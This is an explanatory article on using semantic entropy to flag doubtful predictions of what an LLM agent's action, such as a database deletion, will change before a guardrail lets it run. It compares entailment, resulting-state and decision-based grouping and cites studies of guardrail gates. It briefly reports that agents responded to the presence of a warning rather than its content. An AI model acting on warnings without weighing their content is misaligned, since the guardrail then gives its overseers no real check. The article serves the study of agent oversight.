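# When two predicted outcomes of an AI agent's action count as the same: meaning, resulting state or decision as the basis of semantic entropy

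## How sampled predictions of an action's outcome become an uncertainty score

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as a database command, a click in a browser or an e-mail, and ordinary software carries them out. Before an action runs, a language model can also predict what it will change. This outcome prediction is a misprediction if it differs from what the action really does. Semantic entropy is one way to spot mispredictions in advance. The model predicts the outcome several times, predictions that amount to the same thing are grouped together, and the entropy measures how widely the predictions spread over the groups. Grouping is the step that isn't routine, because two predictions can amount to the same thing in more than one sense, and the sense the designer chooses determines which predictions look doubtful.

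### Why an agent predicts first

Agents often cannot test an action on a copy of their environment before taking it. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) explain that a company's workspace may hold millions of entries under different access restrictions, which makes copying it faithfully impractical or forbidden. Testing the action on the live system may permanently delete or alter shared records. An agent can instead use a world model, which estimates how the environment would respond to an action without executing it. Li and colleagues' model can first look up facts in the real environment, but only through queries that change nothing.

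A guardrail is software that checks an agent's action before it runs. It doesn't have to predict the action's outcome. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reads the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. It either allows the action or blocks it with a short explanation, and if the action is blocked, the agent proposes another. *SafePred* (2026) argues that some harms appear only several steps after the action that caused them, so it adds predictions of future states to this kind of check.

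A prediction can enter the decision as advice or as a gate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction. As advice, the prediction is added to the agent's other information, and the agent can keep or revise its action. With a gate, a decision rule maps the predicted outcome to go or no-go. Go executes the action, and no-go blocks it, sends it back for revision or passes it to a person. A misprediction does its most direct damage at the gate, because it leads to a wrong verdict unless the rule gives the predicted and real outcomes the same verdict.

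Such gates have had mixed results. On simulated digital workflows, Zhao and colleagues found that a gate raised the safety scores of all four agents they compared. The agent built on GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 on safety but fell from 89.8 to 85.2 on task completion. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that ended in a confirmed safe success rose for one agent and fell for the other three. On the digital workflows, using the gate also took about 6.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as making no predictions.

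Some of the trouble came from the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues compared them with recorded runs, models with respectable overall accuracy still missed many of the risky cases, and their predictions of risk got worse for later steps. A score that marks doubtful predictions would help with these errors, but not with every problem. Some of the safety gains survived even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, which suggests that the agents were partly reacting to the presence of a warning rather than its content.

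### From samples to a score

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy for question answering in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They designed it because a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, while a user cares about what the words mean. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" and so appear uncertain about the capital of France when it is uncertain only about phrasing.

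The procedure has four steps, here applied to outcome predictions.

1. **Draw N predictions.** The same model gets the same prompt N times, at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely next token; at zero it would largely repeat itself, and the samples would agree whatever the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1. Kuhn and colleagues had found 0.5 to work best, because a higher setting makes the answers more varied but also less accurate. Ten remains a common number: *LProp* (2026), a method for tracking uncertainty through an agent's run, uses ten sampled runs for the semantic entropy baseline it compares itself with.
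2. **Group them.** An equivalence criterion is the rule that says when two predictions count as the same, and the groups it produces are clusters. The model or program that applies the rule is the judge. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, list the judges in use for ordinary text: a model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, a general LLM that labels or grades the pair, or a numerical measure of similarity between the two texts.
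3. **Compute each cluster's share p.** The shares add up to 1.
4. **Compute the entropy and compare it with a threshold.** The formula, with the sum running over the clusters, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If all samples fall into one cluster, H is 0. An even split between two clusters gives 1 bit, and ten samples in ten clusters give log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. When H exceeds the threshold, the guardrail treats the prediction as suspect and may consult a person or gather more information before it lets the action run.

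Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers about France, "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted separately, the answers have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Counting the first two as the same answer gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, although the model has not changed. The paper gives these entropies as 0.94 and 0.33 because it uses natural logarithms.

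The shares in the third step can be calculated in two ways. In the original method, the program multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the successive tokens of each sampled text, adds up the results within each cluster, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Long texts get tiny probabilities just because of their length, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them, a correction they concede has little theoretical justification. The other method, discrete semantic entropy, uses only the fraction of samples in each cluster, so a cluster with three of ten samples has a share of 0.3.

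The two versions can differ noticeably when there are few samples. Suppose the three answers about France turn up once each. Weighting by probability gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits, whereas counting gives shares of two thirds and one third and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The gap closes with more samples because likely answers turn up more often, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detect errors about equally well. Counting is the practical choice for agents. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the frontier models used to build agents do not consistently disclose token probabilities, and that those probabilities carry less information in long free-form text.

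Setting the threshold is a separate problem. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) choose the threshold that makes the entropy scores on each side of it cluster as tightly as possible around their own average. This method needs no examples with known right answers, but its defect for a guardrail is that it doesn't account for how much harm a missed error would do.

Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling adds five to ten times the computation of a single answer. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail built around a world model that needs less computation, already cites the computation per action as a reason to avoid look-ahead by language models. Sampling ten predictions would be hard to justify for every click but might be worthwhile before a deletion on a production database.

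### What the score detects, and how to grade it

Semantic entropy detects only errors on which the samples vary. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If all samples repeat one wrong answer, the entropy is zero. Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work that the method won't catch such consistent mistakes.

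Sampled predictions can vary without being wrong. *PlanU* (2025), a planning method for LLM agents, separates randomness in the environment, such as a coin flip, from randomness in the model's text generation. A model that predicts heads in half the samples and tails in the other half has described the coin correctly, yet its predictions have one bit of entropy. Many software actions are not random in this way. The effect of a deletion on a database depends on the database's contents and settings at that moment, so disagreement among predictions of a deletion more likely means that the model lacks some fact about the database.

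Researchers mostly grade an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has 0.5. For example, if two wrong predictions have entropies of 1.5 and 0.4 bits and three right ones have 0, 0.5 and 0.9 bits, there are six pairs of a wrong and a right prediction. The first wrong prediction has higher entropy than all three right ones and the second has higher entropy than only one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A tied pair would count as half. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a score can have a high AUROC and still perform badly in a guardrail whose threshold is badly set.

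Semantic entropy did well by this measure on the task it was built for. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of question sets and models, against 0.691 for the same kind of entropy without grouping. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier found that ten answers to a trivia question fell into 3.89 clusters on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on those questions, nearly as high as the 0.83 for semantic entropy.

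These results come from short factual questions and models that have since been surpassed, so they may not hold for agents. Oh and colleagues tested other uncertainty scores, based on token probabilities or the model's stated confidence, on a benchmark of customer-service agents and got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. They did not test semantic entropy because they considered that repeatedly sampling whole long runs would take too much computation. Predicting the outcome of a single action takes much less computation than sampling a whole run, so that objection is weaker here.

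### Ten predictions of one deletion

In a hypothetical example of the sorting problem, an agent manages an online shop's database and proposes to delete all sessions (records of customers' visits) last seen before 2026. Some orders in another table refer to sessions through a foreign key, a link that must always point to an existing row. Depending on the link's configuration, the database may refuse to delete a session that an order refers to, or it may delete the order too. The model's prompt does not include this configuration. Asked ten times what the deletion will do, the model gives the following answers, where "old sessions" means those last seen before 2026.

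| No. | Prediction | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old sessions go and nothing else changes. | A |
| 2 | Nothing changes except that the old sessions go. | A |
| 3 | The old sessions go, about 4,000 rows, and nothing else changes. | A |
| 4 | About 4,000 rows of old sessions go and nothing else changes. | A |
| 5 | The old sessions go, nothing else changes, and the table gets faster. | A |
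| 6 | The database rejects the statement. | B |
| 7 | The database refuses to run the statement. | B |
| 8 | The database rejects the statement with a foreign-key error. | B |
| 9 | The old sessions go, and so do the orders linked to them. | C |
| 10 | The old sessions go, and so do the orders linked to them. | C |

The shop's decision rule is to block the action if anything outside the sessions table is lost.

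The number of different predictions in this table depends on which ones count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem when they asked a model for the launch date of a television service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The judge put them in separate clusters, so a correct answer was flagged as a suspected confabulation. The words "about 4,000 rows" in predictions 3 and 4 raise the same difficulty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that wording is an especially poor guide for actions, since two different database queries may return the same result, and the same call may do different things once the environment has changed. They conclude that semantic entropy over actions needs an equivalence relation made for the task, which off-the-shelf entailment models do not supply.

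There are three main candidate criteria for treating two predicted outcomes as the same. Bidirectional entailment requires that each prediction follow from the other, given the context. State equivalence requires that both outcomes leave the chosen environment variables, such as the rows of the sessions and orders tables, with identical values. Decision equivalence requires that the decision rule give the same go or no-go for both.

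## Same meaning: grouping predictions that entail each other

Bidirectional entailment requires each prediction to follow from, or entail, the other, so the members of a cluster all make the same claims. This criterion takes less preparation than the other two. State equivalence requires a designer to choose the environment variables that matter and find a way to read their values from a prediction, and decision equivalence requires a decision rule. Entailment requires only the texts and a judge, so it applies equally to a database command, an e-mail, a payment or an action the designer never foresaw. The predictions must be in ordinary language, because entailment clustering fails on program code.

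Grouping predictions only when they entail each other also keeps apart those that differ on a consequence. If one prediction includes the loss of customer orders and another rules it out or leaves it open, an accurate judge of entailment won't group them. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which consequences will matter. Judging entailment can also take little compute. Kuhn and colleagues used an existing entailment model without further training, and it compared two answers faster than their main model could generate a single token.

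### How the algorithm builds clusters

The clustering algorithm is greedy, meaning that it handles the samples one at a time and never revisits a decision.

1. The first prediction starts the first cluster.
2. The program compares the next prediction with one representative of every existing cluster, namely the cluster's first member. It puts the context in front of both texts, and the judge classifies the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
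3. The program swaps the two texts, and the judge classifies them again.
4. If both verdicts are entailment, the prediction joins the cluster. If it matches no representative, it starts a new cluster. The program then returns to step 2 with the next prediction.

The context matters because short answers often depend on it. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the word "Paris" alone doesn't entail that Paris is the capital of France, but it does when it follows a question asking for France's capital. For an outcome prediction, the context is the proposed action and the information the model has about the environment. In that context, "the database refuses" means that the database rejects the proposed deletion.

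Applied to the ten predictions about the shop's database, the algorithm produces six clusters, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Predictions | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | The old sessions go and nothing else changes |
| 3, 4 | 2 | The same, with the number of rows |
| 5 | 1 | The same without the number, but with a faster table |
| 6, 7 | 2 | The database refuses |
| 8 | 1 | The database refuses, with the type of error |
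| 9, 10 | 2 | The old sessions and their linked orders go |

Prediction 3 entails prediction 1, since deleting about 4,000 old sessions is a way of deleting the old sessions. But prediction 1 doesn't entail prediction 3, because it gives no number. Prediction 3 therefore starts its own cluster, which prediction 4 later joins. Predictions 5 and 8 each end up alone in the same way, because each adds one remark.

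Here the program compares 28 pairs of texts, each in both directions. Ten samples form 45 pairs, but the program would compare all of them only if every sample ended up in its own cluster.

### Why the order of the samples can matter

Comparing a new prediction with a single representative of each cluster is reliable only if equivalence is transitive: if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X must be equivalent to Z. Exact bidirectional entailment is transitive, so it sorts any set of texts into clusters in only one way. A trained model's judgments may not be. If the model accepts near-matches, it may judge X equivalent to Y and Y equivalent to Z, but reject X and Z because the two small differences add up.

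The entropy can depend on which prediction the program reads first. Suppose three predictions about a deletion differ only in the number of rows: "about 4,000" (X), "a few thousand" (Y) and "about 3,000" (Z). A lenient judge matches X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z. If X comes first, Y joins it. The program compares Z only with X, so Z starts a new cluster and the entropy is 0.92 bits, a clear sign of doubt. If Y comes first, X and Z both join it and the entropy is zero, which indicates no doubt.

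Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may depend on the order of comparison. They noticed no problem when they inspected the results, but they did not report how often the order changed a cluster. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) lists the lack of transitivity among the method's practical weaknesses, because designers have to add rules of thumb to make the judge's verdicts consistent. A designer can at least check for the problem easily by clustering the same samples in several orders and seeing whether the entropy changes.

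### A model that is certain but varies its details

The more serious objection would remain even if the judge were perfect. Wang and Holmes imagine a model that is certain of the answer to a question and knows many facts, each of which is enough to justify it. The model gives the same answer every time but supports it with different facts. Very few of the responses then entail one another, so the semantic entropy is as high as if the model had no idea of the answer. Wang and Holmes use this case to argue that an uncertainty score should depend on what the user values in a response, which need not be its full meaning.

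Outcome predictions are prone to this problem because an action usually has several effects, and the model has no rule for how many to mention. A prediction of the deletion might include the number of rows, the running time, the disk space freed, the log entry and the customers who will have to sign in again. Two predictions entail each other only if they mention the same effects and agree on all of them.

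Suppose a model is certain about everything the deletion will do, but each prediction independently includes or omits each of three true side remarks with even odds. No two of the eight possible combinations entail each other, so each forms its own cluster. Each remark adds 1 bit of entropy, for a total of 3 bits. A second model writes tersely and is uncertain whether the database will carry out the deletion or refuse it. Its predictions fall evenly into two clusters, so their entropy is 1 bit. A guardrail that ranked the models by semantic entropy would rank the second as more trustworthy, even though it is the one that is uncertain about the outcome.

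If the predictions include still more optional details, every sample can end up in its own cluster, whatever the action. All actions then get the same maximum score, so the score can't be used to tell which ones the model understands.

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives examples of agreeing answers that an entailment model failed to match. In one pair, both answers gave warm blood and hair as the features that mammals share, but one added "like humans and dogs". In another, both answers stated that mitochondria supply cells with energy, but one added that the cells are in the body.

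Relaxing the criterion to accept entailment in one direction would be dangerous for a guardrail, although it would let a prediction with an extra detail join the cluster of the plainer one. "The old sessions go, and so do the orders linked to them" entails "the old sessions go", just as a prediction with a row count does. The two would merge, and the lost orders would be hidden in a cluster of harmless deletions. In the running example, the words "nothing else changes" prevent this, but a model won't always write them. The logical relation between the two texts is the same whether the extra detail is a row count or a disaster, so no rule based on that relation alone can ignore row counts and still keep disasters separate.

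A designer can reduce the problem by asking for short predictions. Researchers who test semantic entropy on question answering commonly tell the model to reply in one brief sentence. But when an action has side effects, a short prediction may leave out the one that should stop the agent from acting.

Grewal and colleagues propose replacing entailment with a graded measure. A model called a sentence encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is low when the embeddings point in similar directions. On one set of short questions, with thresholds chosen to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible, semantic entropy classified 56 to 67 per cent of the correct answers as reliable, depending on the model, while the embedding score classified 74 to 78 per cent as reliable. The embedding score also classified more of the wrong answers as reliable,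 22 to 33 per cent compared with 17 to 23 per cent. A guardrail that used the embedding score would make fewer needless interruptions but let more mispredictions through.

### Comparing only what the question asks

One can also answer the objection while keeping meaning as the criterion, by comparing only the part of the text that answers the question and ignoring supporting facts and asides. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) develop this reply in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They divide every method in this family into a comparison of pairs of answers and a formula that turns the comparisons into a score. In their view, researchers have spent their effort on the formula, but the comparison limits the methods.

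They first tested the usual comparisons on answers whose relation they knew. For 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct answer a model had given with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and when. The entailment model's average score for these equivalent pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. Extra detail in the longer answer explains only part of this. If the model had reliably scored the long answer as entailing the short one, the average would have been about 0.5 or more even if every score in the other direction had been 0. The model evidently also handled bare names poorly, and a second test supports this, with a score of 0.27 for 1,000 pairs of a full sentence and the bare name it contained.

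Sentence encoders failed in the opposite direction. Hoche and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 correct answers so that only the key fact changed, for example from Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The encoder gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. But it gave only 0.36 to the equivalent pairs of a sentence and a bare name, so no single threshold can sort both kinds of pair. Comparing the answering model's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its next word, worked no better. Contradictory answers with the same last four words scored 0.87, though the researchers found only 491 such pairs.

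Their remedy is to train an encoder for this one purpose. It receives the question together with an answer. The training data consist of triplets: a correct answer a, a second correct answer p to the same question, and an incorrect answer n to that question. With s for the similarity of two embeddings, training minimises

loss = max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two correct answers exceeds the similarity between the first correct answer and the wrong one by at least 0.2. Since the wrong answer has the same topic and often nearly the same wording, the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving weight to the words that state the answer. For semantic entropy, the program puts two answers in the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

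Hoche and colleagues substituted this comparison into seven existing uncertainty scores and tested each on 18 combinations of a model and a question set, about half of which used questions about images. The change improved performance in 120 of the 126 settings. The mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The best modified score reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best unmodified one. The comparisons also became about 30 times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

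Kernel language entropy, the strongest unmodified score, used the same entailment model as ordinary semantic entropy, but kept the model's graded entailment probabilities instead of reducing each pair to a yes or no. So part of semantic entropy's weakness in these tests comes from drawing hard boundaries between clusters, and part comes from the entailment model itself.

The unmodified results also suggest that variation in answer length can badly hurt performance. Semantic entropy with entailment clusters had a mean AUROC of 0.58 on a set of trivia questions, whereas Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 on questions from the same collection. On questions people had entered into a search engine, the mean AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Kuhn's team had prompted for trivia answers of a few words, while Hoche and colleagues deliberately left length and form open. The models also differed,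 so length may not account for the whole gap. But the open format is much closer to how an agent would describe what its action will do.

The choice of wrong answers used in training contributed more to the gain than seeing the question did. Removing the question from both training and testing lowered the AUROC of the best score only from 0.76 to 0.74. Training with wrong answers taken from other questions lowered it to 0.71, and training with no wrong answers lowered it to 0.65, below the 0.68 of the untrained encoder. The encoder seems to learn what counts as an answer mainly from wrong answers that are nearly right.

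None of these tests involved predictions of an action's outcome. Applying the method to such predictions raises a difficulty because the training assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, which is reasonable for "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" but not for "What will this deletion change?" One correct prediction may mention that linked orders disappear, while another may mention only the sessions. If both are labelled correct, the encoder learns to treat the loss of the orders as a minor detail.

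A narrower question avoids this. "Which tables will lose rows?" has one right answer, and on the running example it would give three clusters: predictions 1 to 5, predictions 6 to 8, and the last two. "Will anything outside the sessions table be lost?" would give two. But to write the first question, the designer has to decide which parts of the environment matter, and the second is the shop's decision rule phrased as a question. Narrowing the question meets Wang and Holmes's objection, but it gives up much of entailment's appeal, which was that it didn't require such choices.

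### How closely the judges match people

Grouping answers by meaning should produce the groups a person would, and Kuhn and colleagues checked this for short answers by labelling 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. Their entailment model's judgements matched the labels 92.7 per cent of the time on trivia questions and about 95 per cent on questions about a given passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, agreement fell to 61 per cent in a smaller check of 100 cases, because many of the answers had become nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Raising the temperature to get more varied predictions therefore risks making them too incoherent to group reliably.

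*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with one human annotator on 131 questions that have more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a continent. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times. The figures below are for the questions where the annotator found several meanings among the answers. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the annotator both grouped together or both kept apart. Normalised mutual information runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much one clustering reveals about the other.

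| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, asked about entailment | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Sentence embeddings, strictest setting | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Sentence embeddings, loosest setting | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The first three judges score similarly, and which one scores highest depends on the measure. The entailment model judged the answers without seeing the questions, so it might have been more accurate with them. McCabe and colleagues also give figures for questions on which all answers meant the same thing, but these are hard to interpret because agreement with a person who sees only one cluster should rise as the setting loosens, yet it is lower at the loosest embedding setting than at the next strictest.

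Even at an agreement of 0.85, the judge would get about seven of the 45 pairs formed by ten predictions wrong. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that splitting paraphrases overstates the uncertainty, while merging different meanings understates it. Their method replaces entailment with clusters of embeddings, and they report competitive AUROCs. But they tuned its two settings separately for each model and question set, using answers already marked right or wrong. The drop in the table from the strictest to the loosest embedding setting suggests why such tuning is necessary. Entailment clustering has no comparable setting to tune, which is an advantage when an agent meets a new kind of action for which nobody has labelled any predictions.

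Semantic entropy can detect errors well even when the clustering is poor. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of 1,670 questions from a British specialist examination in obstetrics and gynaecology ten times. According to the abstract, which doesn't define success, clustering by meaning succeeded for only 30 per cent of the questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, a score based on token probabilities. On 105 questions for which specialists judged the answers, its AUROC was 0.97.

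The likely explanation is that AUROC reflects only the order of the entropies. If a judge splits equivalent answers about as often when the model is right as when it is wrong, the entropies all rise but their order stays largely the same. The increase does matter for a guardrail with a fixed threshold. If the designer sets the threshold on one-line answers and the agent then writes a paragraph about each action, the guardrail will stop many actions whose outcome the model predicted correctly every time.

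## Same resulting state: grouping predictions that leave the environment identical

The strongest argument for state equivalence is that a guardrail checks an agent's action because the change it makes might do harm. The guardrail should therefore compare predictions by the changes they describe, not by their wording. A model that mentions disk space in only some of its predictions then no longer looks uncertain, unless the designer has chosen disk space as one of the environment variables to compare.

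### Turning a prediction into a list of values

The designer first chooses the variables, V = (v₁, …, vₖ). A language model or an ordinary program then extracts the value that each prediction y implies for every variable, which gives a list s(y). Two predictions y and y′ belong to the same cluster if s(y) = s(y′), that is, if all k values match.

The contents of the sessions table and the orders table are enough to serve as the two variables for the shop's database. Grouped by these two variables, the ten predictions form three clusters.

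| State | Predictions | Sessions table | Orders table | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | Old sessions gone | Unchanged | 0.5 |
| B | 6 to 8 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.3 |
| C | 9 and 10 | Old sessions gone | Linked orders gone | 0.2 |

The entropy is 1.49 bits, compared with 2.52 bits for the six clusters that bidirectional entailment produced. The row count in predictions 3 and 4 no longer affects the grouping, because the sessions table loses the same rows whether or not a prediction counts them. The faster table in prediction 5 and the type of error in prediction 8 also have no effect, because V doesn't include them.

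Comparing values also makes the order of the samples irrelevant, because equality is transitive. And the judge reads each of the ten predictions once, instead of comparing 28 pairs in both directions.

Disagreement between state clusters is also stronger evidence of error than disagreement between entailment clusters. If the action has only one possible outcome, two predictions that give different values to the same variable can't both be right. At most one of the three states in the table will follow the deletion, so at least half of the ten predictions must be wrong. A guardrail can calculate this without knowing what the deletion will do. Entailment clusters don't support this inference, because predictions in different clusters, such as 1 and 3, can both be true.

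*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to computer programs. Incoherence is the probability that two programs a model writes for the same task behave differently, and the paper proves that it sets a lower limit on the model's error. If a task has one correct behaviour, at least one of two differing programs is wrong, so the probability of a difference is at most twice the probability that a single program is wrong. A model whose programs differ 40 per cent of the time is therefore wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. In a study of 16 models on two sets of programming tasks, incoherence alone detected two thirds of the incorrect programs without false positives. Low incoherence does not guarantee low error, because programs that all behave alike may all be wrong.

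### Grouping programs by what they do

Grouping programs by their behaviour is the closest tested analogue of state equivalence. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) gives an example of why a program's text is a poor guide to its behaviour. Two models were asked for a function that counts the passengers over 60 in a list of records. GPT-3.5 wrote three programs with slightly different loops that all read the age from the right two characters of each record. CodeGen, an open model, wrote three programs that look almost identical but read the age from three different wrong places. Grouping by behaviour therefore puts the three correct programs in one cluster and each wrong program in its own.

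The most direct way to find such clusters is to run the programs. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, run every sampled program on the same inputs and record its outputs, including any crashes and their error types, as its execution signature. Programs with identical signatures form a cluster. The signature has the same role as the list of values s(y). Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, use the same method as an approximation, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every possible input. The method puts programs that differ only on untested inputs in the same cluster.

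Sharma and David instead used symbolic execution, which replaces concrete inputs with variables and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path. Their tool searches for an input on which two programs differ. If it finds none within ten seconds, the programs go into the same cluster, even though a longer search might have found a difference. On easy problems, GPT-3.5's uncertainty had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests its first program passed, or −0.51 when every sample counted equally. With entailment clusters the correlation was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Unlike the entropy defined earlier, their score adds up −log p over the clusters without weighting each term by p, so a very rare cluster raises it much more.

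The largest comparison used a language model to judge the programs instead of executing them. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, gave five models from OpenAI and Google 1,711 programming problems. For each problem, each model wrote one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 1. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged whether pairs of programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs, and the greedy algorithm clustered the programs using its verdicts. Functional entropy is the entropy of these clusters. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models.

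| Language | Problems | Entailment clusters | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 386 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL (database queries) | 270 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The entailment figures, for both semantic entropy and a simple count of the clusters, are close to chance because the entailment model could hardly distinguish one program from another. For over 80 per cent of the Python and SQL problems, it put all eleven programs into one cluster, so the entropy was zero whether the code was right or wrong. With long prose answers, an entailment model tends to do the opposite and put answers that agree into separate clusters.

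The entailment model's output did contain some information that the clusters lost. When Bouchard and colleagues skipped the clustering and used the model's graded probability that two programs do not contradict each other, the AUROC rose to 0.70–0.71 on Python and 0.67–0.79 on SQL. They suspect this measure did well on SQL because database queries read somewhat like English.

### Errors of the judge and errors the samples share

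Bouchard and colleagues also ran the Python and SQL programs to check the judge. In more than 93 per cent of the clusters with at least two members, all members gave the same result. This check was weaker for SQL because they knew only whether each query passed the benchmark's tests, and two queries that fail can do so for different reasons.

Wrong splits were more common than wrong merges. Among Python programs with identical outputs, the judge placed between 10.3 and 17.9 per cent outside the largest cluster for that output. For SQL the figures were 42.4 and 45.1 per cent, but these are upper limits, because two queries that pass the same tests may still differ elsewhere. The AUROCs for SQL held up despite the extra clusters. For a guardrail, a wrong split is safer than a wrong merge, though it is disruptive if it interrupts a person each time.

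The choice of judge mattered only moderately. A smaller Gemini model gave almost the same AUROCs, while GPT-4o-mini lowered some by up to 0.07. Shuffling the samples and repeating the clustering typically changed the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Most of this change probably came from randomness in the judge, since a score that doesn't depend on order changed about as much.

Behavioural clustering also costs less than drawing the samples. Ten additional Python programs from GPT-4o cost about 3.6 cents per problem, and judging them cost between 0.2 and 1 cent. Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most settings.

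Even a perfect judge would miss an error that the samples share, and Wei and colleagues found that such errors are common. They drew six programs per problem from each of two small open models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, and looked at the easy problems on which at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved in the same wrong way on 31 per cent of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

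Their remedy is to pool samples from different models. The pool's entropy equals the models' average entropy plus a term for their disagreement. If one model always predicts state A for the shop's deletion and another always predicts state C, each has an entropy of zero, but the pool has an entropy of 1 bit. With three programs from each model, the share of problems with five or more matching wrong programs fell to 6 per cent. Part of this fall is automatic, because five of the six can now match only if both models make the same mistake. But under a strict limit on false acceptances, the pooled score also improved the accuracy of decisions about which programs to accept by 53.4 per cent.

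### Why predictions are harder to compare than programs

These experiments support grouping by consequence, but the sampled programs are proposed actions, so their entropy measures uncertainty about which action to propose rather than about what a given action will do. A model could write the same deletion statement ten times, giving a functional entropy of zero, and still be unable to predict whether the deletion will also remove the orders.

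Programs are also easier to compare than predicted states, because a researcher can run them. A predicted state exists only as text, so someone or something has to extract its values first. If the designer could run the deletion on a copy of the database, the guardrail wouldn't need the predictions or their entropy. The evidence from execution therefore comes from cases where agents least need to predict outcomes.

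The definitions of equivalence that Bouchard and colleagues gave their judge would need changes too. Their SQL judge counts two queries as equivalent only if they return the same rows on every valid database. An agent acts on one particular database, so two deletions that remove the same rows from it have the same result, even if they would remove different rows from another database. Deletions also ordinarily return no rows, so the judge would have to compare the resulting tables. The Python definition is looser and ignores minor differences in how programs handle unusual inputs. A destructive command is likely to do something unexpected on such inputs, so a guardrail shouldn't ignore those differences.

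Calculation can close some of the gap between running an action and describing it. The world model of Li and colleagues looks up facts through queries that change nothing, and it can also write short Python programs. When an outcome follows mechanically from the facts, such as the text of a document after a phrase has been replaced, the program's output becomes the prediction. Removing this tool lowered the agents' success on all three benchmarks. In the shop, such a system could look up how the foreign key is configured and list the orders that refer to old sessions.

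Li and colleagues also sampled up to four predictions of each result and had the model combine them into one, which raised task success further. Grouping those predictions by resulting state would instead measure how much they disagree before they are combined.

### Choosing the variables

A designer has to choose which variables to include in V. Li and colleagues point out that the full state of a company's workspace is far too large to write out for a language model. V is always a small part of the environment, and the choice of variables determines what counts as disagreement.

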